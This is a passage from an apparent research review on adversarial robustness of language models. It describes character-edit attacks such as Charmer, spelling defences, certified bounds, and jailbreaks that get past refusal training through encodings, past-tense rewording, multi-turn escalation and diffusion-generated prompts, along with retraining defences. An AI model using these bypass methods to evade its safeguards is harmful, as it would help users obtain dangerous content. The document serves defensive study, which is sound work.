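Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, calculate how many texts lie within a given edit distance of a sentence. A 50-character sentence has 101 places to edit, made up of its 50 characters and the 51 gaps before, between and after them. With an alphabet of 60 characters, an attacker can put any of the 60 or nothing at each place. Replacing a character with nothing is a deletion, and putting a character in a gap is an insertion. A single edit can therefore produce at most $101\times61=6{,}161$ variants.

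A second edit starts from any of these variants. Each has up to 51 characters and so up to 103 places. In general, the set $\mathcal S_k$ of texts within $k$ edits of a sentence $S$ obeys

$$|\mathcal S_k|\;\le\;\prod_{j=1}^{k}\,(|\Gamma|+1)\,\bigl(2(|S|+j)-1\bigr),$$

where $|S|$ is the length of the sentence and $|\Gamma|$ is the size of the alphabet. For the example this comes to:

| Edits | Places to edit at the last step | Variants, at most |
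|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 6,161 |
| 2 | 103 | 38.7 million |
| 3 | 105 | 248 billion |

The bound counts some texts more than once, since deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo". For one edit the excess is slight, as the true number is at most 6,011. For two edits the bound is roughly double the true number, because the same pair of edits can usually happen in either order. This makes no practical difference, because a training set of 10,000 such sentences would still have well over a hundred billion two-edit variants. Real texts are often longer and so have more variants; news items in one standard collection run to 844 characters. A larger alphabet also increases the number of variants. Unicode contains more than 150,000 characters, and an attacker who could use them all would have about 15 million one-edit variants of the 50-character sentence.

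Adversarial retraining needs only the variant with the highest loss, not the whole list, and a search can often find a bad one quickly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attack, Charmer, goes through these steps:

1. It puts a space in each of the 101 places in turn, or removes the space if there is one already, and records the model's loss.
2. It keeps the 20 places where this raised the loss most.
3. It tries all 61 options at each of those places, which takes 1,220 more runs of the model.
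4. It keeps the worst variant and, if the model still answers correctly, starts again from there.

Two edits therefore take about 2,640 runs of the model instead of up to 38.7 million. But the search can miss pairs of edits that only do harm together, because it fixes the first edit before it looks for the second. It could also discard a place where a space is harmless but another character would do harm. In tests with one edit, trying more than 20 places added little.

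Charmer's search makes it a serious attack. When allowed up to ten edits, it fooled a BERT film-review classifier on every review the classifier had got right, using 1.47 edits on average. A faster version attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, prompted to do the same task, and succeeded on 95.47% of reviews with 2.55 edits on average. TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for similar ones, succeeded on 85.79% and changed about 21 characters each time. But Charmer needs the model's scores for many altered inputs. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested texts that had fooled one model against a second model, at most 55.48% worked, and for news items at most 9.77%.

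Character edits can also get past refusal training. Charmer made the chat model Vicuna 7B comply with all 50 harmful requests in a test set after 3.4 edits on average. Llama 2-Chat complied with 94% of them, but only after 28 edits on average, which is too many to pass for typing errors. These figures may be too high because they come from the older test of success that scans for set phrases.

Searching real text at every training step is feasible for a small model but slow. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) timed BERT's training on a set of film reviews. Ordinary training took 79 minutes, while training with a search for harmful word swaps took about 1,500 to 1,600 minutes. Training with shifted embeddings took about 160 minutes but gave the least protection against word swaps. In a 2026 test, however,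 retraining of this type did stop random scrambling of characters.

### What retraining on each kind of attack achieves

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether protection carries over between character and token attacks. They retrained BERT to judge film reviews as positive or negative, using either Charmer with a single edit or TextGrad, which replaces tokens. They retrained each version in-loop for one pass through the data and repeated this with five random starting points. They then attacked the models with Charmer, again limited to one edit, and with TextFooler.

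| Retrained on | Clean accuracy | Character attack success | Token attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Token attacks | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Character attacks | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |

Each kind of retraining helped against its own kind of attack but gave no useful protection against the other. This is probably because token attacks replace familiar tokens with other familiar tokens, so a model retrained on them never trains on fragments like "doc" and "##tro". Likewise, training on fragments doesn't prepare a model for a correctly spelled review in which several words have changed.

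Abad Rocamora and colleagues also conclude that token retraining makes a model weaker against character attacks, but the evidence is thin. The increase in vulnerability is 3.3 points, while the five runs had a standard deviation of 4.9. Accuracy under character attack rose for about the first 400 training steps and then declined, which suggests some conflict between defending against the two kinds of attack. The evidence is solid that token retraining gave the model no protection against character attacks.

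The comparison also favors character retraining, because the character-trained model was tested on the attack it had trained on, whereas the token-trained model was tested on TextFooler after training on TextGrad. That mismatch may explain some of the difference between 20.3% and 71.4%. Word swaps may also be harder to defend against, since they allow far larger changes than one character.

Success rates leave out the reviews that a model gets wrong before any attack. Combining them with clean accuracy gives the share of all reviews that the model classifies correctly under attack. For a one-edit attack, this share is about 33% without retraining, about 69% with character retraining and about 26% with token retraining. Token retraining lowers the share mostly because that model makes more mistakes on clean reviews. Character retraining also reduces clean accuracy, by about five points. The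 vulnerability to typos here came from the training data, and character retraining removed much of it.

These figures apply only to single edits. Without retraining, attacks succeeded 64% of the time with one edit and 100% with up to ten, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained only on single edits to resist ten. Training with more edits would cover more attacks, but each extra edit requires another round of search for every training example and makes a change in meaning more likely. Changing one letter turns "now funny" into "not funny", and a model trained to give both the same label would learn something false.

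### Spelling correction

Some defences try to correct typos before the model reads the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two of these, from 2019 and 2020. One uses a separate network to recognise misspelled words and restore them. The other, called robust encoding, groups words with similar spellings and gives the classifier only the group, so many typos don't change its input.

The developers of both defences had tested them against attackers who followed five rules: don't edit the same word twice, don't edit a word's first letter, don't edit its last letter, don't edit words of fewer than four characters, and use only lowercase English letters. The rules come from research on reading, which found that people can usually recognise a word whose inner letters are wrong. A real attacker has no reason to follow them. The table gives Charmer's success rate on film reviews with all the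 rules in place, with one dropped at a time, and with none.

| Rules followed | Word recognition | Robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| All except the limit on short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All except the limit on repeated edits | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All except the limit on last letters | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| All except the limit on first letters | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| All except the limit to lowercase letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
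| None | 100% | 100% |

Robust encoding performs almost perfectly in the first row, but it fails almost every time once the attacker may use characters other than lowercase letters. The space is one such character. Both defences treat whatever stands between two spaces as a word, so adding a space inside a word splits it into two fragments, which they interpret separately.

The pattern was similar on two other tasks, where dropping the lowercase rule raised the attack success rate against robust encoding from 2.93% to 96.63% and from 1.05% to 94.62%. On a third task, robust encoding held the rate to 65.93% even with no rules. But its clean accuracy was 48.74%, about what a program that always answers "yes" would get on a roughly balanced yes-or-no task, and no attack could change that program's answers.

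Newer models haven't made spelling correction reliable. With Llama-3.1-8B, Zhu and colleagues found that a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on reading questions and 13% on mathematics. When letters were swapped, it lowered accuracy on both, because it often replaced a misspelled word with a real but incorrect one. They also built a repair method that looks for oddly split words. It detected these words well but restored the original only 67% to 70% of the time, and it brought no significant gain for any of four models. A wrong word can do more harm than a fragment, because it looks normal and changes the meaning. Using a second model to rewrite the text also gave inconsistent results.

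A spell-checker cannot detect a typo that turns one valid number into another, such as 14 into 41. On math problems that the models had solved without typos, swapping characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when the swap was in a number and 33% of the time otherwise.

### Current large models

Most recent tests use random typos, which are easier to resist than edits chosen by an attacker. They show how much trouble ordinary misspellings still cause, and so give a lower limit on what an attack could achieve. Zhu and colleagues altered one character, or swapped two neighbouring ones, in a tenth of the words in four sets of questions. Average accuracy was:

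| Model | Clean text | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than the small models, but with reasoning on it lost as much to wrong keys as Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues think longer reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. GPT-5.4 was tested on only 100 questions per set, so some of the difference between its two modes could be due to chance.

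Some of the drop in scores from character swaps comes from changes to the problem itself rather than the model's fragility. With reasoning off, swaps lowered GPT-5.4's score by 15 points on mathematics and one point on reading questions. If a swap changes a number, the problem has a different correct answer, and a model that solves the altered problem correctly is marked wrong. This doesn't explain the results for wrong-key typos, which lowered scores by 4 points on mathematics, 11 on reading and 16 on everyday physical reasoning.

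Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report smaller losses in *Brittlebench*. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. The most damaging of several changes to words, such as typos, odd spacing and dropped words, lowered scores over six tests by an average of 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.32 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 9.42 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 lost almost as much as the small Llama model, though it was far more accurate overall. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Zhu and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction, but reasoning did not come close to solving the problem in either test.

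The other results vary a great deal:

- In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), typos in 5% of words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.01% and GPT-4o mini's from 82.10% to 74.85%. With typos in 75% of words, GPT-4o mini still scored 68.78%, so the first few typos did over half the damage.
- In French, heavy keyboard errors cost six models between 0.89 and 4.02 points, according to *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), and larger models lost less.
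- *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) covers 18 open models and reports noticeable drops in both small and large ones.
- Korean combines several letters into one block per syllable, so a single wrong letter produces a different character. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), such errors hurt Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than deleted spaces did.

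Large models have improved since BERT and can often work out a misspelled sentence. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of words with scrambled letters, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 was almost as resilient to misspellings as people are. For most users, a loss of two points hardly matters. It matters more for security, because an attacker can try many typos and keep the one that works.

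### Changing how the model reads text

Developers could also make the tokens less sensitive to spelling, for example by varying the tokenisation during training. A 2020 method called BPE-dropout randomly skips some of the merges that build tokens, so the model is trained on "doctor" sometimes whole and sometimes in pieces, and learns that they mean the same thing. Zhu and colleagues think this sort of training is the only option left once a typo has destroyed the information needed to undo it, but they did not test it. Tao and colleagues found that training on noisy text improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% without lowering it on clean text.

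Byte-level models go further and have no learned vocabulary. They read text as bytes, and a plain English letter takes one byte, so "doctor" and "doctro" are both six-byte sequences with the same first four bytes. Of Altıntaş and colleagues' 14 models, the byte-level one was among the most robust, along with one whose tokeniser looks ahead before deciding where to split. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, but a byte is a very short token, so the byte-level model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text while one of the others trained on 471. That makes its robustness more impressive, but short tokens also mean that a byte-level model needs several times as many steps to read the same amount of text.

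Retraining may also work better on models that read bytes instead of tokens. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a byte-level version made from it. Both trained on altered questions from a test of everyday inference. On text with spaces between all the characters, the original model's score stayed at 46.59% after ten passes through the data, while the byte-level version's rose from 48.78% to 56.07%. If this holds for other models, the tokeniser limits what retraining can achieve against some character changes, however many examples a developer adds.

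Reading text as bytes doesn't solve the problem of look-alike letters, because the Cyrillic "a" is stored as two bytes, neither of which matches the single byte of the Latin "a". A model that takes images of text as input could do better, because the images preserve the shapes that a person sees. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025), such a model lost half as much accuracy as a token-based one when letters in film reviews were replaced. Invisible characters should not affect an image-based model if they leave the image unchanged.

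### Guarantees for a few edits

For small classifiers, a developer can sometimes prove that no attack within a given edit distance will work, without searching through the variants. Let $g(S)$ be the score of the classifier's answer on text $S$ minus the score of the next-best answer. Suppose that a single edit can never change this margin by more than $K$. Then for any altered text $S'$,

$$|g(S)-g(S')|\;\le\;K\,d(S,S'),$$

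where $d$ is the edit distance. The answer can't change as long as $K\,d(S,S')$ is smaller than $g(S)$. If $K$ is 1 and the margin is 2.4, the answer is safe from any two edits, including all 38.7 million possibilities in the earlier example. A third edit might change it.

The hard part is keeping $K$ small without making the classifier useless. The LipsLev method does this by dividing each layer's output by the most that the layer can magnify a change, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) tested it on convolutional networks, which have a simpler design than today's language models. LipsLev needs only one run of the network per text and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. On news items in four topics, it guaranteed a correct answer for 38.80%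 of texts under any one-character edit and for 13.93% under any two.

LipsLev's guarantee is useful for one edit, but for two edits it covers fewer texts than always answering "World" would. The four topics are equally common, so that answer would be right on 25% of texts, and no number of edits could change it.

*CERT-ED* (2024) uses smoothing instead. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of a text, and the method combines the results. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it would still win after a certain number of edits to the text. Replacements are the worst case in the calculation, so a text that is safe from $r$ replacements is also safe from any mixture of $r$ insertions, deletions and replacements. This approach doesn't depend on the network's internal design, but it needs many runs for every text.

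Both guarantees rely on a short list of possible answers with a score for each. A chat model has no such list, so there is no single margin to measure. Even if there were one, a guarantee for one or two edits would not cover the 28 edits that Charmer needed on average against Llama 2-Chat.

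## Why do rewordings, encodings and long conversations get past models trained to refuse?

A model that refuses a harmful request may answer it when someone rewords it, writes it in a simple code or leads up to it over several messages. The model usually understands these versions well, but it complies because its refusal training included few examples in these forms. Typos can work differently, by breaking a word into fragments that the model misreads.

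### Abilities generalise further than refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, as well as to refuse, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other two aims. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model acquires its abilities from a much larger and more varied body of text than the examples that teach it to refuse, so it can follow many kinds of input that its refusal training did not cover.

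Encoded requests illustrate this best. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from safety tests by OpenAI and Anthropic and gave them to three models of the time, both as plain text and in a standard encoding that makes text look like a random string of letters and digits.

| Model | Complied, plain text | Complied, encoded | Refused, encoded | Unclear answer, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
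| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from this attack mainly because it could not read the code. GPT-4 could read it and complied with a third of the requests. Wei and colleagues expected larger models to learn more codes, which would give developers more abilities to guard. They inferred their explanation from how the models behaved, because they had no access to the training data and could not check whether it lacked encoded requests.

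Claude v1.3 also shows that training against one kind of attack may not protect a model from others. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed. It even refused a harmless question asked in that form. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked. At least one of the three strongest attacks also worked on 99% of 317 further requests.

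Those strongest attacks mostly combined simple techniques. One combination worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, far more than any single technique did. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a similar result for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One way of framing requests drew out harmful content in one of seven harm categories, and adding a second technique raised this to five. The study is small, and its explanation, that combined demands overload the model's safety reasoning, is untested. But combinations are hard to cover by retraining, because ten techniques can combine in 1,013 ways and a training set that covers each technique separately includes none of these combinations.

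More recent evidence on encodings supports the same conclusion but is weak. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, none released after 2024. A judge model rated 62.3% of answers to obfuscated requests, such as encoded ones, as at least partly harmful, compared with 53.4% for requests framed as hypothetical and 7.7% for direct requests. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 64% for obfuscated requests and 0% for direct ones.

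However, the judge rated only 7.1% of the answers to obfuscated requests as fully harmful. A non-expert who checked some answers found much less harm than the judge did, and Niloy and Rahaman call their headline figure provisional. Their second judge, which looked for set refusal phrases, recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. This error was a large part of why Llama-3.1-8B seemed to fail on 40.8% of all prompts, compared with 18.4% according to the first judge.

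### The past tense and other languages

An attacker doesn't need a code to leave the range of the refusal examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They allowed up to 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them drew out a harmful answer. They also tried the future tense. With GPT-4 as judge, the success rates were:

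| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Repeated attempts account for only part of the effect, since a single past-tense rewording worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The last row matters most for retraining because R2D2 had trained against optimised suffixes, yet a change of tense still got past it on nearly every request. A stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, lowered the past-tense figures to 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2, so the size of the gap is uncertain but still large.

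Developers already knew about attacks that add suffixes optimised on another model. Scored by the same judge, suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewordings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. Whatever OpenAI had done to stop suffixes evidently did not stop this much simpler attack.

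Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons why the past tense works better than the future. Refusal examples may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as harmless. Results from OpenAI's early reasoning models give some support to the second explanation. Summaries of their reasoning included warnings that a request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because it referred to the past. The attack succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview, though many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much.

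The past-tense gap was easy to close once researchers knew about it. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on past-tense versions of 50 others. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when these refusals made up 2% of the training mix, and to 0% when they made up 5%, although at 5% the model also refused more harmless requests. The model could therefore recognise past-tense requests as harmful, and had only lacked examples. The test covered no other rewordings, so it doesn't show whether the model learned anything beyond the past tense.

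The evidence on translation is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models complied with harmful requests translated into languages with little training text. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite other work in which refusals tended to carry over between languages. Both findings could be true if refusals carry over to widely used languages but not to rare ones.

### Conversations of several turns

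In a multi-turn attack, the attacker pursues a harmful aim over several messages, adapting each one to the model's last answer. The best-known example, Crescendo, starts with an innocent topic and moves gradually towards the harmful one, so that each message looks harmless by itself. A model whose refusal examples are all single requests may never have trained on such a conversation.

Multi-turn attacks have had high success rates in recent tests. *MultiBreak* (2026) tested a collection of them on five models. On every model, the attacks succeeded within ten tries on more than 78% of harmful requests according to one judge, and more than 88% according to another. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. The success rate was higher at the third turn than at the second for every model, and reached 82.3% for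 Gemini 2.0 Flash.

It is less clear that the conversation itself makes these attacks succeed. Extra turns give an attacker extra attempts, and some requests would have succeeded at once. *ADVERSA* (2026) records the round in which each attack worked. Attacks succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and one of five with Gemini 3.1 Pro, all on the first message. Only one success in the whole test came after the attacker was refused and changed approach. The sample is too small for the rates to mean much, but a larger study could use the same record to separate the effect of a conversation from that of a good opening message.

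The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published multi-turn success rates, because the studies' set-ups differ too much. It recommends that testers report the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation starts afresh between trials, and whether one harmful answer counts as a success or the model has to complete a harmful task.

### Training on one kind of attack and testing on others

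If missing examples are the problem, a developer can add them. *MIXAT* compares the effects of adding different examples to the training of the same model, Zephyr-7B. One version, R2D2, was trained on optimised suffixes. Another was trained on persuasive rewordings, in which a language model rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column counts a request as a success if any of six attacks, or the plain request itself, succeeded.

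| Trained on | Suffixes (GCG) | Persuasive rewording | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 45% | 77.5% |
| Rewordings | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Shifted embeddings | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% |
| Rewordings with shifted embeddings (MIXAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
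| The same, plus suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training on adversarial suffixes stopped suffix attacks completely, but persuasive rewording still succeeded 65% of the time. Training on rewordings had the reverse effect, and both models had the same worst-case attack success rate of 77.5%.

Training on one kind of attack sometimes protected against another. R2D2 was trained only on suffixes, yet PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, succeeded against it on just 7.5% of requests. That figure is doubtful because Xhonneux and colleagues reported a success rate of 40% or more for PAIR against R2D2. An attack that uses a second model to write prompts can vary a lot in strength with its settings.

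MIXAT combines the two kinds of change by rewording a request and then shifting the embeddings of the reworded version. About half of its training batches use rewordings, and the rest use the original requests. Its worst case was 15% (the paper's text gives 12.5%, a difference of one request). A version that trained on rewordings and shifted embeddings separately reached 22.5%. These two results differ by only three requests, but the gap between either one and 70% or more is far too large to be chance.

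Training on rewordings alone did even worse on a bigger model, Qwen2.5-32B. For every request, at least one attack still worked, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%. MIXAT lowered the share of requests on which at least one attack worked to 7.5%. Rewordings were therefore useful mainly as starting points for a further search.

### Why shifted embeddings protect against some texts

Embedding-space retraining, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, never searches for adversarial text. It takes a harmful request with token embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$ and searches the set

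$$\mathcal S_{\text{emb}}=\{(e_1+\delta_1,\dots,e_n+\delta_n):\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

for the most harmful shifts, taking ten steps along the gradient. The limit $\epsilon$ is between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding.

This set excludes suffixes and most rewordings. A suffix adds tokens, while every member of the set has exactly $n$, and a rewording usually replaces tokens instead of shifting them slightly. So the protection against suffixes in the table is a side effect. It plausibly arises because a suffix works by pushing the model's processing of the request towards a harmful answer, and training against the worst small shifts makes that processing harder to push.

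Two experiments support this. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a Gemma model on the same data without any embedding attack, it became no more robust, so the refusal examples alone did not produce the gain. They also compared Gemma models trained with different values of $\epsilon$ and found that the loss under embedding attack and the loss under GCG rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.99. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests that they compared only four models.

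The method fails most often against rewordings. For Mistral-7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% and AutoDAN's from 65% to 0%, but that of PAIR, which rewords the request, fell only from 90% to 77.5%. For Phi-3-Mini, PAIR's success rate stayed at 40%. The method trains on a small region around the original request, and a long story containing the same request lies far outside that region. MIXAT addresses this by also training on regions around rewordings.

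What a model learns from an attack depends on the training objective as well as the perturbation set. The variant that penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour used the same embedding attacks, and PAIR's success rate fell to 7.5% on Mistral-7B and 0% on Phi-3-Mini. The Mistral model also refused about a third of a set of harmless requests, but the Phi-3 model still answered 90% of them.

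Refusal also depends on how a request is phrased. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that common training sets phrase nearly every harmful request as a command. R2D2 refused the command "Tell me a story" but told one when they asked politely. Similarly, it refused harmful commands but could comply when the same requests were phrased politely. The model had partly learned to refuse a grammatical form, which explains both errors.

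### Sampling a wider range of prompts

Hu and colleagues generate their more varied training prompts with a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, so they produce answers to given prompts. A diffusion language model fills in gaps anywhere in a text, so it can be given a harmful answer and generate prompts that would plausibly come before it.

Hu and colleagues call their method Distributional Adversarial Training. For each harmful behaviour in their training data, they sampled 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers, which gave 1,600 prompts. They then trained the model with embedding attacks on these prompts and added a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary requests.

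The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests to Llama3-8B. Best-of-N resubmits a request many times with random changes to its characters. Latent adversarial training is like embedding-space retraining but shifts the activations in later layers. Circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal representation of harmful content.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct request | Diffusion prompts | At least one |
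|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Shifted embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MIXAT with suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts with shifted embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

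Diffusion prompts succeeded 77% to 94% of the time against the earlier defences, all of which look strong against GCG and PAIR. Training on diffusion prompts alone fixed that weakness but left the model vulnerable to random character changes. Each component alone left a worst-case attack success rate of 88%, and combining them lowered it to 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combined method's worst-case rate was 18%, compared with 75% for MIXAT with suffixes and 93% for shifted embeddings.

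Embedding attacks leave the data gap described earlier, because they search thoroughly around each prompt but start from too few prompts. Diffusion samples provide more starting points, but the search gap remains because there is no search around them.

Training on a greater variety of prompts helped only when those prompts could get past the model. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%. When they used the 16 least effective of the 1,000 candidates instead of the 16 most effective, the success rate was 61%, worse than with a single effective prompt.

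They also offer a theoretical argument. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average loss on real prompts, each under its worst embedding shift, and let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. If the size of the loss never exceeds $M$, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\;\le\;2M\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the diffusion model's prompts for a given harmful answer differ from real ones, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. In practice the bound promises little, because nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for natural language. It also assumes prompts straight from the diffusion model, whereas the training kept only the most effective 1.6% of them.

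### A worst case depends on the list of attacks

The worst-case attack success rate against Llama3-8B trained using MIXAT with suffixes was 15% in tests by MIXAT's developers and 77% in tests by Hu and colleagues. The two teams used different requests and judges, but most of the difference comes from the diffusion prompts, since no other attack in Hu and colleagues' tests worked on more than 4% of requests.

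Without the diffusion prompts, the ranking of the two methods would probably reverse. The remaining columns imply a worst case between 4% and 10% for MIXAT with suffixes, and between 8% and 18% for the method of Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues trained on this kind of prompt, though with different harmful requests, while MIXAT did not. A fairer test would include a kind of attack that neither method had trained on. Neither test included encoded requests or multi-turn conversations, so even 36% may be far too low an estimate for an attacker who can use those.

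### Evidence that protection can carry over

In some experiments, protection extended well beyond the attacks used in training. *ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves a model's weights unchanged and adjusts its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The method selects a fifth of the heads and learns to turn each one's output up or down depending on the input. It learns these adjustments from adversarial examples, much as retraining does, though it isn't retraining in the strict sense.

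Obidov and colleagues drew their harmful training examples equally from plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG, then tested five models on nine attack families, six of which the training had left out. The unprotected models rejected 71.2% of the attacks on average. With 30 training examples, half of them harmless, the average rose to 96.6%, and with 120 it rose to 99.1%. The models still answered about 97% of ordinary requests. Models given standard fine-tuning on the same 30 examples rejected almost as many attacks but answered only a quarter of ordinary requests.

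These results suggest that protection can extend beyond the training attacks, but five of the six unseen families are optimised token strings, like GCG. The sixth, PAIR, is a better test of whether protection extends to new rewordings. On OpenChat-3.5, the easiest model to attack, rejection of PAIR rose from 30.2% to 82.1% with 30 examples and to 92.3% with 120, although the human-written jailbreaks in the training data may have resembled PAIR.

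The variety of attacks within a family probably mattered more than whether the family was in the training data. With 30 examples, the protected OpenChat model rejected at least 90.6% of each unseen family of token strings, but only 74.0% of new human-written jailbreaks, a family it had trained on. Human-written jailbreaks differ widely from one another, so five examples probably cover less of their family than five optimised strings do.

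Obidov and colleagues also ran adaptive versions of GCG and PAIR, which searched for prompts that would get past the protected models themselves. The protected models' average rejection rate was 85.2%, compared with 59.2% for the unprotected models. For this test, the harmful training examples were all plain requests, and this narrower training data may explain part of the drop from 96.6%. Obidov and colleagues did not test encodings, translations or multi-turn conversations, or report a worst-case rate.

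## Does finding new attacks and retraining again close the gap?

When a new attack gets past a retrained model, the developer can retrain on that attack, attack the new model, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. In-loop retraining does this on a small scale. In the slower cycle described here, each round trains a new attacker or runs a large new search against a finished model, so it can find attacks that a quick search would miss.

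The computation needed to find the next attack is a better measure of progress than resistance to the attacks just used in training, because the model usually resists those whether or not the gap is closing. Let $C_n$ be the computation an attacker needs to find an attack that works half the time on the model after round $n$. If $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are 100, 300 and 900 units, the process is converging, because fewer and fewer attackers have enough computation for the search. It is also converging if the same search effort finds attacks that work less and less often. If the values are 100, 110 and 95, the developer is only blocking known attacks, and attackers can find new ones with about as much computation as before.

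### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The most thorough test of repeatedly finding attacks and retraining comes from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the experiments, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

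In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. This attacker could play unlimited games against a frozen copy of KataGo and query its network, but had no access to its weights. KataGo needs about 64 search steps per move for superhuman play. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps per move, and 72% when it used ten million. Training the attacker took a tenth of the computation used to train KataGo.

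The attacker is a generally poor player that amateurs can beat. It wins by steering the game into positions where KataGo's stones form a ring around a small enemy group. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is and loses all of it. A person can easily avoid this by capturing the small group first. Several other leading Go programs had the same weakness, and a member of Wang's team learned to beat them this way without computer help.

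### Retraining KataGo

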